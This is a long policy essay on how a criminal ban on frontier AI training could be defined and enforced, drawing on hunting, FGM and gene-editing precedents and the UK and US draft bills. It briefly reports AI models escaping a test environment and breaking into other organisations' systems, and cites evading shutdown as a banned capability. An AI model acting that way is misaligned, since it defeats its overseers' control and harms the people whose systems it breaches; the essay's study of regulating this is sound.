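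Campaigners on both sides have tried to separate convictions linked to organised hunts from the rest. In 2013 the authorities charged 110 people and courts convicted 56, only six of whom had links to a registered hunt, according to Countryside Alliance's *Just six of 56 Hunting Act convictions*. If the same share held from 2010 to 2017, about 35 of the 329 people convicted had such links, or between four and five a year. Protect the Wild (2026), which wants tougher laws, arrives at a similarly low number. It counts at least 59 convictions for illegal hunting in the almost 21 years since the Act began, against the 44 that a Conservative MP, Stuart Anderson, had cited in Parliament. Both figures must refer mainly to organised hunts, since the total for all offenders is several times higher. A total of 59 works out at fewer than three convictions a year, in a country with hundreds of hunts.

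In the season to March 2026, the League recorded 488 reports of foxes being chased. The reports don't prove that crimes took place, since some may describe the same chase and some chases may have been accidental. Anderson nevertheless took the low number of convictions as a sign that hunts obey the law.

Courts probably convict poachers more easily than huntsmen because a poacher has fewer excuses. Most of the exemptions require the landowner's permission, which he does not have, and he can't say that his dogs were following a trail. An organised hunt has permission, an innocent explanation and usually a good lawyer. Under a ban on AI training, courts could likewise convict careless small companies more often than large developers with legal departments.

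The ban did change behaviour in some cases. The Waterloo Cup, England's most famous hare coursing competition, took place for the last time in February 2005, a few days before the Act came into force. Its organisers could not have claimed to be holding a public coursing competition by accident, whereas hunts can say they were following a trail. Illegal coursing continues, but no longer as a public event. According to Full Fact, the Countryside Alliance cites what it says are hundreds of prosecutions a year as a reason not to extend the ban.

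### Repairing the hunting ban

Scotland replaced its 2002 ban with a stricter one in 2023. The Scottish definition of hunting includes searching for an animal, so Wright's argument would fail there. Using more than two dogs requires a licence, trail hunting is itself an offence, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Some Scottish hunts have disbanded.

The government proposes to make it an offence to take part in trail hunting in England and Wales. Defra would define trail hunting as directing a dog to find and follow an animal-based scent, or an artificial imitation of one, that someone has laid for the purpose. Landowners who "knowingly cause or permit" it would also be guilty. Their knowledge would then be much easier to prove, because the prosecution would have to show only that they knew about the trail hunting, which hunts organise openly. But the law would also punish people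 who lay a trail, follow it and never harm a fox.

If trail hunting is banned, huntsmen may just claim to have been drag hunting, which the government wants to keep lawful. In drag hunting, hounds follow a scent that does not imitate an animal's. The League has asked for a new offence of reckless hunting, as well as prison sentences and the removal of exemptions. A recklessness offence would deal with the accident defence more directly than a ban on trails, since a huntsman who takes foxhounds through a wood full of foxes surely knows the risk.

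The consultation on these plans closed in June 2026. Officials were still analysing trail hunting in October, according to ShootingUK's *Corvid trap review to report by April 2027* (2026). In mid-November the government said only that it remained committed to a ban, and the League was asking for legislation no later than the next parliamentary session (Black, 2026, *Tougher action needed to enforce fox hunting ban*).

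A ban on frontier training would face a problem like trail hunting, because a lawful run looks the same as a forbidden one until it passes the limit. The ruling on searching would also matter, because a company that has bought the chips and collected the data has not yet trained anything. If the ban carried long prison sentences, prosecutors could at least charge an attempt once the company went beyond mere preparation.

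Frontier developers are easier to monitor than hunts in most ways. A frontier training run lasts weeks, uses as much electricity as a town and produces detailed logs, and only a few companies can afford one. A chase lasts minutes and may leave no evidence except shaky film. However, anyone can film a hunt from a footpath, but nobody outside a data centre can tell what its chips are computing.

### Female genital mutilation

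Female genital mutilation (FGM) is the cutting or removal of parts of a girl's or woman's external genitals for non-medical reasons. The 1985 Act made it a specific crime throughout the UK. A 2003 Act raised the maximum sentence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from five to 14 years. It also extended the law to UK nationals and permanent residents who do it abroad, because some families were taking girls overseas.

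The first trial took place only in 2015. Prosecutors accused a London doctor, Dhanuson Dharmasena, of repeating an earlier mutilation when he stitched a patient after she gave birth. The law exempts surgery connected with childbirth, and the jury acquitted him in less than half an hour. The first conviction came in February 2019, more than 33 years after the original ban. The defendant was a mother whose three-year-old daughter had arrived at a hospital bleeding heavily. In 2023 a jury convicted Amina Noor of helping to have a girl cut in Kenya in 2006. That crime was discovered because the girl told a teacher about it when she was 16.

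Female genital mutilation usually takes place within a family, and the victim is often too young to describe it. When she is older, she would have to give evidence against her parents. The few other people who know are mostly relatives, and if the cutting took place abroad, British police can't examine the scene.

Offences that British law covers may also be rarer than the campaign figures suggest. In 2015 Alison Macfarlane and Efua Dorkenoo estimated that 137,000 women and girls in England and Wales had undergone FGM, but most of them had migrated from countries where it is common, and many were cut before they arrived. The English health service recorded about 5,700 women and girls with FGM for the first time in 2015–16. Only 18 of them had undergone it in the UK, and around ten of those cases were genital piercings. Britain could probably have convicted more people, though, since French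 courts have convicted about 100 under ordinary laws against violence, helped by doctors who examine young children at routine check-ups.

In 2015 Parliament added several measures that reduced its dependence on catching the person who did the cutting:

- Doctors, nurses, teachers and social workers in England and Wales must tell the police if a girl under 18 says that she has undergone FGM, or if they see physical signs of it. A professional who fails to do so risks disciplinary action.
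- A parent or carer commits an offence if someone mutilates a girl under 16 in their care, with a maximum sentence of seven years. They have a defence if they took reasonable steps to protect her, or if they did not think there was a significant risk and could not reasonably have known of one. They bear only an evidential burden on these points.
- A family court can make an FGM protection order for a girl at risk, for example to take away her passport or forbid a trip. The court does not need proof of any crime, but breaking the order is a crime, with up to five years in prison.

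By the end of 2022, courts had made more than 600 protection orders, and there had been one conviction. Nobody knows how many mutilations the orders prevented, because a girl can be the subject of several and some families might not have gone ahead anyway. But the orders let a judge act on a risk before the girl's flight leaves, whereas a prosecutor has to wait until she has been harmed.

Defenders of the FGM law argue that it helps families refuse FGM. Since 2012 the government has printed a small leaflet for people to carry abroad, which explains that FGM is a serious crime in the UK. A mother under pressure from relatives can show it to them and blame the law. This sounds plausible, and conviction counts would not include the cases it prevented.

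A ban on frontier training could use both the reporting duty and the orders, with engineers, auditors and computing suppliers replacing doctors and teachers. Like parents, these people would often have ties to the suspect, such as a salary or a large contract. The British duty applies only when a professional has seen signs of FGM or the girl has disclosed it. This makes it easier to obey than a duty to report every suspicion, but it misses most early warnings. A developer could also move abroad to avoid the ban, although that would be harder than it is for a family. The authorities could list nearly every site large enough for a frontier run, whereas FGM takes minutes in a private home and they can't identify in advance the families who might do it.

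### Gene-edited babies in China

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited at the embryo stage to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade using genetically altered embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty.

Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui with illegal medical practice, an offence meant for people who treat patients without a medical qualification. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues, sentencing him to three years in prison and fining him three million yuan, then about $430,000. The charge applied because none of the three was a qualified doctor. If a licensed fertility specialist had done the same thing, prosecutors might have had no suitable offence to charge.

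China closed the gap in March 2021 by making it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in serious circumstances, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The offence does not cover the editing itself, so laboratories can continue to study edited embryos. Implantation is also fairly easy to prove, because it happens on a particular day, in a clinic, with several people in the room.

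He Jiankui had entered his experiment on gene-edited babies in a public registry of clinical trials, where a journalist at MIT Technology Review found it before the authorities did. He was planning to announce the births anyway. His team had forged an ethics approval and sent other people to take blood tests in place of HIV-positive volunteers. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans for months, and at least one, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, had known of the pregnancy. Some objected privately, but none is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities.

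Of the three cases, He Jiankui's is the most like frontier training. Few people had the skills for the work, and colleagues in the field had some idea of what was going on. But He wanted scientific fame, which he could not get in secret, whereas an AI company can profit from a banned model by secretly using it internally. On the other hand, He needed only a small laboratory and a cooperative clinic, while a frontier developer needs thousands of chips and a power supply that neighbours and grid operators will notice.

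Defenders of the restrictions on embryo editing can point out that nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since He's conviction. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to repeat the experiment, but he is not known to have done so. The criminal law may be one reason, but so may the remaining risk of unintended changes to DNA and the condemnation of He by most scientists in the field. Interest in the technique has continued, and in 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

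China punished He Jiankui only after the gene-edited twins were born, when no court could reverse the edits. Officials can still stop an AI training run in its third week, but only if they know about it by then.

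## What exactly would a ban on frontier training forbid?

Officials can only stop a training run if the law tells them which runs are illegal. A legislature could define the forbidden act in at least four ways:

- by outcome: nobody may build a superintelligent system
- by precursor: nobody may build a system with a listed dangerous ability, such as hacking without human help
- by compute: nobody may train a model with more than a certain number of FLOP
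- by developer: companies of a certain kind, such as those with very large research budgets, may not train new frontier models

Suppose a company wants to train a commercial assistant on a general mix of text and computer code, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its engineers can use smaller runs to predict fairly accurately how well the finished model will guess the next word of a text. They are much worse at predicting whether it will be able to break into a bank's network or design a better AI model. Whether the company may start the training run depends on which definition the legislature chose.

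### Superintelligence as the forbidden outcome

ControlAI says it wrote its *UK ASI Draft Bill* with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Section 3 defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. An AI system qualifies if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

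This definition does not depend on how intelligent a system is. It might cover a fairly narrow hacking system that could shut down police communications, yet it would exclude a system that outperformed every chemist but could not threaten the state.

ControlAI circulated this draft in May 2026, and the bill that Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September has almost the same definition. Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quote the bill's definition with "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities", which makes no obvious legal difference. Both accounts mention controls on precursors but don't list them, so the lists may have changed since May.

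The US bill would outlaw any AI system that meets either part of its definition. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes the first part as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The second part covers AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

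Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had summarised the first half more broadly, as covering systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference could decide whether a product already on sale is legal. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). If he is right, Astra arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks, but it may not exceed them in most. A court would apply the enacted text rather than the summaries.

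On the first day of the example run, the company's model is a set of mostly random numbers that can't do anything. The company has not built superintelligence, and nobody can prove that it will. By the last day the model might be superintelligent, but then the system the ban was supposed to prevent would already exist. ControlAI's draft tries to close this gap by also forbidding reckless activities and activities "designed to develop" superintelligence, but the company will reply that it designed its run to produce an assistant.

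Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who writes on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, criticised this approach in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). She argued that a ban on whatever might lead to human extinction cannot do its job, because regulators have to act before the harm occurs. In other dangerous industries, the law punishes people for creating hazardous conditions even if no accident has occurred. She wanted an AGI ban to similarly name the dangerous steps along the way.

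Her criticism is strongest against definitions that depend on actual harm. Section 3 depends instead on what a system can do, so prosecutors would not have to wait for an attack. But they would have to convince a jury, probably with laboratory tests, that the software could defeat the police or the army, and the defence would call experts to dispute this.

One advantage of a definition by outcome is that it doesn't go out of date. It would still cover superintelligence built with a method that nobody foresaw, on a tenth of the expected hardware.

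### Precursors in the US bill

The US bill also forbids some systems that fall short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, according to Reason. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

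The sponsors' statements point to two more abilities. Casar said the bill would halt "the capacity to develop biochemical weapons". Sen. Bernie Sanders' office first announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of an ability that would make a system illegal.

The ban's scope depends largely on whether a court would treat the six characteristics as a complete list. If it did, the phrase "could lead to" would only explain why Congress chose them. If it treated them as examples, the phrase could cover abilities the bill doesn't mention, such as a good long-term memory, since almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence in some way.

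The first characteristic is also difficult to apply because acceleration depends on the user as well as the system. A model might halve the time a 20-person start-up needs for an experiment but barely help a large laboratory whose researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips. The bill treats the capacity as a property of the system, so a court would have to decide whose research to measure.

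The example company is legally safe on the first day, because its model has no abilities yet. In the sixth week, its testers find that the half-trained model can break into a practice network. The company now possesses a system with a forbidden characteristic, whether or not it meant to build one, but a conviction would also depend on its state of mind. A responsible company would test its model every few days and stop training in time, while a less responsible one might avoid testing because each test could produce evidence against it.

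### Skills, resources and accelerants in the UK draft

ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and what it calls accelerants. The Home Secretary would have to list compute, defined as the capacity of AI chips to perform operations, as a resource. Suppliers would then keep records and submit reports. Listing compute wouldn't limit how much of it a developer may use, so size alone would not make even a run of 10^30 FLOP an offence.

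A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four and could add others. A system has such a skill only if it can act "independently", meaning that any human involvement is nominal or falls short of real control.

| Skill | What the system can do independently | Possible borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity attack | Gain unauthorised access to computers or networks | A tool that companies use to test their own defences |
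| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into actions likely to cause serious harm | A companion chatbot that persuades a lonely user to cut off his friends |
| Financial resource acquisition | Obtain or control enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff | An AI agent that runs an online shop and pays for its own servers |
| High-risk technology development | Design, make, modify or buy technology that is a substantial risk to the public | An engineering model that designs heavy drones |

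The US bill makes a system illegal if it has a listed ability, whereas ControlAI's UK draft makes it an offence to work towards a "material improvement" in a skill, meaning one that an expert evaluator would consider a meaningful increase. Under the UK draft, a company therefore could not set out to train a model to be better at hacking, but it could keep selling a model that is already good at it, unless that model met the definition of superintelligence or the Home Secretary ordered the company to stop.

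Developers would also have to take precautions against improving these skills by accident. The Home Secretary would prescribe the precautions, which must include filtering the training data and making sure that training does not reward the wrong behaviour. This suits the example company fairly well, because it can find out on the first day which precautions the law requires and take them, even though it doesn't know what its model will be able to do.

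The precautions are a problem because they must cover even harmless abilities that are likely to carry over into a precursor skill. A model that gets better at finding software bugs to fix usually also gets better at finding bugs to exploit. If the Home Secretary applied the rule strictly, it would prevent most improvements in programming ability, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

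An accelerant is a research aim that would make superintelligence much more likely. The Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research as an accelerant, meaning the aim of having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

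The section on skills disregards human involvement that is only "nominal or perfunctory", but the section on accelerants has no such rule. A company could perhaps stay within the law by paying an employee to approve every stage in advance, even if she never rejected anything. The accelerants section also has wrong cross-references, because its rule on autonomy refers to itself instead of to the definition of automated research. Judges can correct obvious slips like this, but a defendant facing a long sentence would raise them.

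### Would the bans cover models already in use?

In Reason, Del Schlangen argues that the US bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies are developing today. His main evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in their September press release that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are among the six characteristics the bill forbids.

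Schlangen also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. People could argue about whether this means that the models "greatly accelerate" research, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no qualifier like "greatly".

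A similar objection applies to the precursor skills in the UK draft. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations. After these incidents, a developer would struggle to argue that no current model can gain unauthorised access to a network on its own.

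In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti insists that a ban is "not about AI in general". Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, has given congressional offices its own draft, which it says would let other AI development continue. But a statement of purpose wouldn't help a defendant if the statute's wording covered his model.

A supporter could also read the US bill narrowly. Automating "the process" of AI research might mean automating all of it, from choosing a question to training the new model. A system that only writes code when an engineer asks would then fall outside that wording, because it automates one task. American judges should resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, which supports this reading. But the bill lists "greatly accelerate" as an alternative to automating, and that phrase could still cover a coding assistant.

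I think the best reply accepts Schlangen's reading.

The sponsors want a pause in advanced AI development. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, which makes most sense if some systems already have them. Casar has said the bill would "immediately halt" abilities such as developing new AI in place of humans. If so, a bill that makes current models illegal would be working as its sponsors intended, and the disagreement is about whether a pause is a good idea.

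Sponsors who give this reply would have to tell voters that a ban on superintelligence also covers products that people use at work. The bill would also need clear transitional rules, because it forbids possession as well as development. Without them, a hospital that had downloaded a capable model could be breaking the law on the day the Act took effect.

### The constitutional rule against vague crimes

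American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague under the constitutional guarantee of due process. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and it must not be so open-ended that police and prosecutors can choose whom to punish.

The most relevant precedent is probably *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal statute imposed much longer sentences on gun offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted as a violent felony any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court struck the clause down because judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough, with little guidance from the statute.

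A defence lawyer would compare "could lead to" with that clause. The phrase also requires a prediction, and it doesn't specify how likely superintelligence must be, so even a characteristic with a one in a thousand chance of leading there would qualify.

The government would have a good answer, at least for the listed characteristics. The court in *Johnson* objected to estimating the risk of an imaginary typical crime, but it accepted that many laws require juries to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. A prosecution under the US bill would concern a particular system that experts can test. Courts also tolerate imprecise wording more when the prosecution must prove the defendant knew what he was doing, and when the law mainly affects businesses that can get legal advice, but they are stricter when the penalty is prison.

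A court would therefore probably uphold a prosecution of a company whose system ran AI research from start to finish, but it might well reject one that relied on "could lead to" alone. Cases about "greatly accelerate" would be the hardest, and Congress could make them easier by setting a numerical threshold and a way to measure it.

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, people must be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what will make them criminally liable. If a statute fails this test, judges can interpret it more narrowly or declare it incompatible with the Convention, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. But judges can quash regulations made by a minister, so the Home Secretary's rules on precautions would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the Act itself.

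### Compute thresholds

Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the example company knows before it starts that its planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would break the law about halfway through. It can calculate this from how many chips it has booked and for how long, and nobody has to predict what the model will be able to do. No ordinary business would reach 10^26 FLOP by accident.

The limit gets weaker over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a model that needed C FLOP when the law passed needs only C / g^t after t years. With a threefold improvement each year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^26 / 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. A developer could then use only 11% of the permitted computation to train a model as capable as those the legislature meant to forbid.

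The threefold figure is close to an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Using results from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That range makes a large difference to how long a threshold lasts:

| Time since the law passed | Halving every 14 months | Threefold gain each year | Halving every 5 months |
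|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 5 years | 5.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

The table shows how many FLOP would give the same capability as 10^26 FLOP did on the day the law passed. The bottom row is the least reliable, since nobody knows whether the trend will last for five years. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the past gain came from methods that help large models more than small ones. If that is right, a developer who stays far below the limit benefits less from better methods than the table suggests.

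A threshold also has to specify which computation counts. Developers now do a lot of further training after the main run, for example by rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematical problems. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, includes this training in the total. If a ban counted only the main run, a company could end that run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and classify the rest of the training as something else. Even a total that includes all training omits the computation a model uses to answer questions, although giving a model more time to work on a problem often improves the result.

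The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposed much lower limits in a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Smaller runs down to 10^22 would be legal but monitored. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which would slow the erosion of the compute limits. But a research ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on computation, because a few people with a modest number of chips can do the research, and in the United States a ban on publishing it would face a free speech challenge.

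MIRI's limit would catch models that most people consider harmless. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which anyone has been able to download since 2024, has 70 billion parameters and used about 15 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, that is

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about six times the limit. A legislature that started at 10^26 and lowered its threshold to keep up with a threefold yearly gain would reach MIRI's figure in a little over four years.

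Congress could let an agency lower the compute threshold, much as it lets the attorney general temporarily add new drugs to the list of controlled substances. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though adding a drug makes manufacturing it a crime. The agency would need to give developers notice, since a training run could otherwise become illegal while in progress.

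Existing thresholds mostly have milder consequences than a ban. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. In the EU, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. A badly chosen threshold in laws like these creates some paperwork for a developer, but in a criminal ban it could send someone to prison for training a harmless model.

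### Defining the ban by developer

A legislature could instead base the rule on the company. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, is about regulation rather than a ban. It proposes regulating companies according to what they spend on AI research and development, and suggests $1 billion a year as a possible trigger.

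The example company can tell from its accounts whether such a law covers it. Better training methods also weaken a spending test less directly than they weaken a FLOP limit, because a company that needs less computation for one model will often spend the savings on the next. But the legislature still has to specify what a covered company may not do. If it bans training frontier models, it has to define them, and it will probably need a FLOP limit or a list of abilities to do so.

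Revenue is a poor test for a ban, because a company can raise a lot of money before it sells anything. The AI developer Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Research spending would be a better measure, as long as the law combined the spending of companies under common ownership. Otherwise a developer could split one project among several subsidiaries.

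Naming the companies in the statute would be simpler but legally risky, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish particular people or companies by legislation. The risk may be manageable, since in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a law that named TikTok and its owner ByteDance, partly because the judges did not consider a forced sale a punishment. The government would find it harder to defend a law that threatened named companies with criminal penalties for training models that their competitors could legally train.

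### Casar's proposal for a narrower ban

In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he referred to the broader bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it, according to Reason.

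The effect of such a bill would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. For example, an engineer asks an AI model to make her company's training code faster. She reads its five suggestions and accepts three, and the next training run takes 20% less time. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes recursive self-improvement as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without human input". Under that definition, neither the engineer nor a company that keeps one person in an otherwise automated process would be breaking the law. If Casar copied the first characteristic from his broader bill, her work might be illegal, depending on how much the model accelerated the company's research as a whole. Under ControlAI's draft, its legality would depend mainly on whether a person had approved the aims and methods before each stage.

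A narrow bill could avoid some of these arguments by combining definitions. It might apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies could not let an AI system start a training run above 10^23 FLOP unless an employee had approved that run in writing. They would know in advance what they had to do, and an inspector could compare the approvals with the records of each run. But the rule would do little to slow research if an employee approved forty runs a day without reading the proposals.

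## Which exemptions would weaken a ban, and would a licence work better?

A clearly defined ban can still fail if it exempts too much. If a legislature exempts an actor, such as the army, prosecutors cannot charge that actor. If it exempts a purpose, such as medical research, defendants have an innocent explanation to offer, as huntsmen did under the Hunting Act's exemptions. If it exempts anything below a certain size, people have a reason to redesign the activity to stay under the limit.

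### Military and state exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2). The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. A company that scraped faces from the internet to build a database solely for an intelligence service would be outside the Act, although Article 5 forbids it to do the same for a chain of shops.

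The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Future of Privacy Forum cites an example from the European Commission's guidelines, in which a company offers a biometric identification system for both law enforcement and national security. That company has to comply with the Act.

A ban on frontier training could exempt all military work or only exclusively military work, and the choice would matter a great deal because the leading developers also work for the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the ban exempted all military work, a company could train a model under a defence contract and then sell it to civilian customers. If the ban exempted only exclusively military work, the company couldn't sell them the model, but its engineers would still learn how to train larger ones.

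A ban may also not apply to the government even when it has no express exemption. British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown, which includes ministries and the armed forces, unless the wording makes clear that it does. For this reason, the UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that the ban on smoking in enclosed workplaces did not bind state prisons. American courts similarly presume that the word "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the Postal Service could not challenge a patent through a procedure that Congress had opened to any "person".

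Sections 11 and 16 of ControlAI's draft of the UK bill make the main offences and the restrictions on precursors binding on the Crown. However, the part on inspections, suspension notices and penalties has no such section. If a Ministry of Defence laboratory trained a forbidden system, it would be breaking the law, but inspectors might not be able to enter without permission. The Home Secretary, who would have to authorise the inspection, sits in cabinet with the Defence Secretary.

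In the United States, Sanders and Casar summarised their bill, S. 5493, as a rule that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Their summary mentions no exemption for the military, medicine or research. Whether the ban would cover the Pentagon may depend on how the bill defines "person" and "entity".

### Research, medicine and safety

The AI Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, though not tests in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release, as quoted in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*.

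These exemptions make sense in a law about products, but in a ban on training they would cover almost everything, since every frontier run is research or development on an unreleased model. A company that only used the finished model in-house might never lose the exemption. Even the AI Act is unclear about in-house development. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission's guidelines treat it as putting a system into service, which the Act regulates, although the Act excludes development before that stage.

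The ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical and safety reasons. Suppose an employer installs cameras that detect anger and stress in warehouse staff, and claims it wants to prevent accidents. The regulator would have to show that the employer had another reason, perhaps by finding that managers used the scores in pay reviews. The Commission's guidelines make the exception harder to misuse. They limit "safety" to the protection of life and health, so preventing theft does not count, and they do not accept general stress monitoring as a medical use. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could interpret the exception more generously.

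Article 5 is stricter about live facial recognition by police in public places. Officers may use it only if it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- locating a suspect in a listed serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years

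National law must also permit it, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused, they must stop and delete the data. A police force that never applied couldn't defend itself a year later by claiming it had been looking for a missing child. Police can still avoid the ban by recording the footage and searching it the next day, which is subject to lighter rules.

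ControlAI's draft is stricter about purposes. Under section 7(3), a developer charged with intentionally working towards superintelligence cannot defend itself by showing that it meant to produce benefits "of any kind", followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as "an adjunct to research for other purposes". By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, would as introduced in February protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published its own safety protocol and transparency report.

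Section 7(3) is less severe than it looks. The prosecution would still have to prove that the work was "designed to" develop superintelligence or make it easier to develop, and the developer could dispute that with evidence of a medical purpose. The section also does not apply to the offence of reckless disregard. For that offence, the court would have to consider any extra precautions the developer took, unless those precautions were meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one.

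### Systems below a size limit

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause in S. 5493 covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Smaller systems would be exempt from the pause but not from the bill's separate ban on systems with a precursor characteristic. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

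Companies often redesign their products to fit a limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

An AI developer could likewise stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or train ten specialised models below the limit and connect them so that each answers the questions it is best at.

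The developer in each of these cases has obeyed the law. Congress could write the law to count the total computation behind all models that a company trains for use as one system. But the company would argue that it had trained the ten models for separate products and connected them later, and the court would again have to decide what someone had intended.

### When are exemptions worth having?

The strongest argument for a military exemption is that other countries may not have a ban. A government might want its own scientists to know what a frontier system can do, so they can test the country's defences against one. A bill that binds the army would also meet opposition from the defence ministry and might never pass.

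How much a military exemption weakens a ban depends on the danger the ban is meant to prevent. The harm of social scoring comes from what an authority does with the scores, so exempting other users of similar software barely weakens a ban on it. If superintelligence is dangerous because nobody could control it, a system in an army laboratory is as dangerous as one in a company, and a military exemption would defeat the purpose of the ban. A government could still let its scientists test defences with existing models, which requires no new frontier training run.

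Safety research has a better claim to an exemption. Evaluators sometimes train a copy of a model to be as good at hacking as possible, to find out what a criminal could do with it. Under ControlAI's draft, this could count as facilitating superintelligence, because the work is designed to improve a precursor skill. The evaluators could go to prison, and they couldn't rely on the benefits of their research as a defence. But a general exemption would be easy to abuse, since frontier developers describe much of their own work as safety research. Parliament could instead exempt named institutes and cap the computation they may use.

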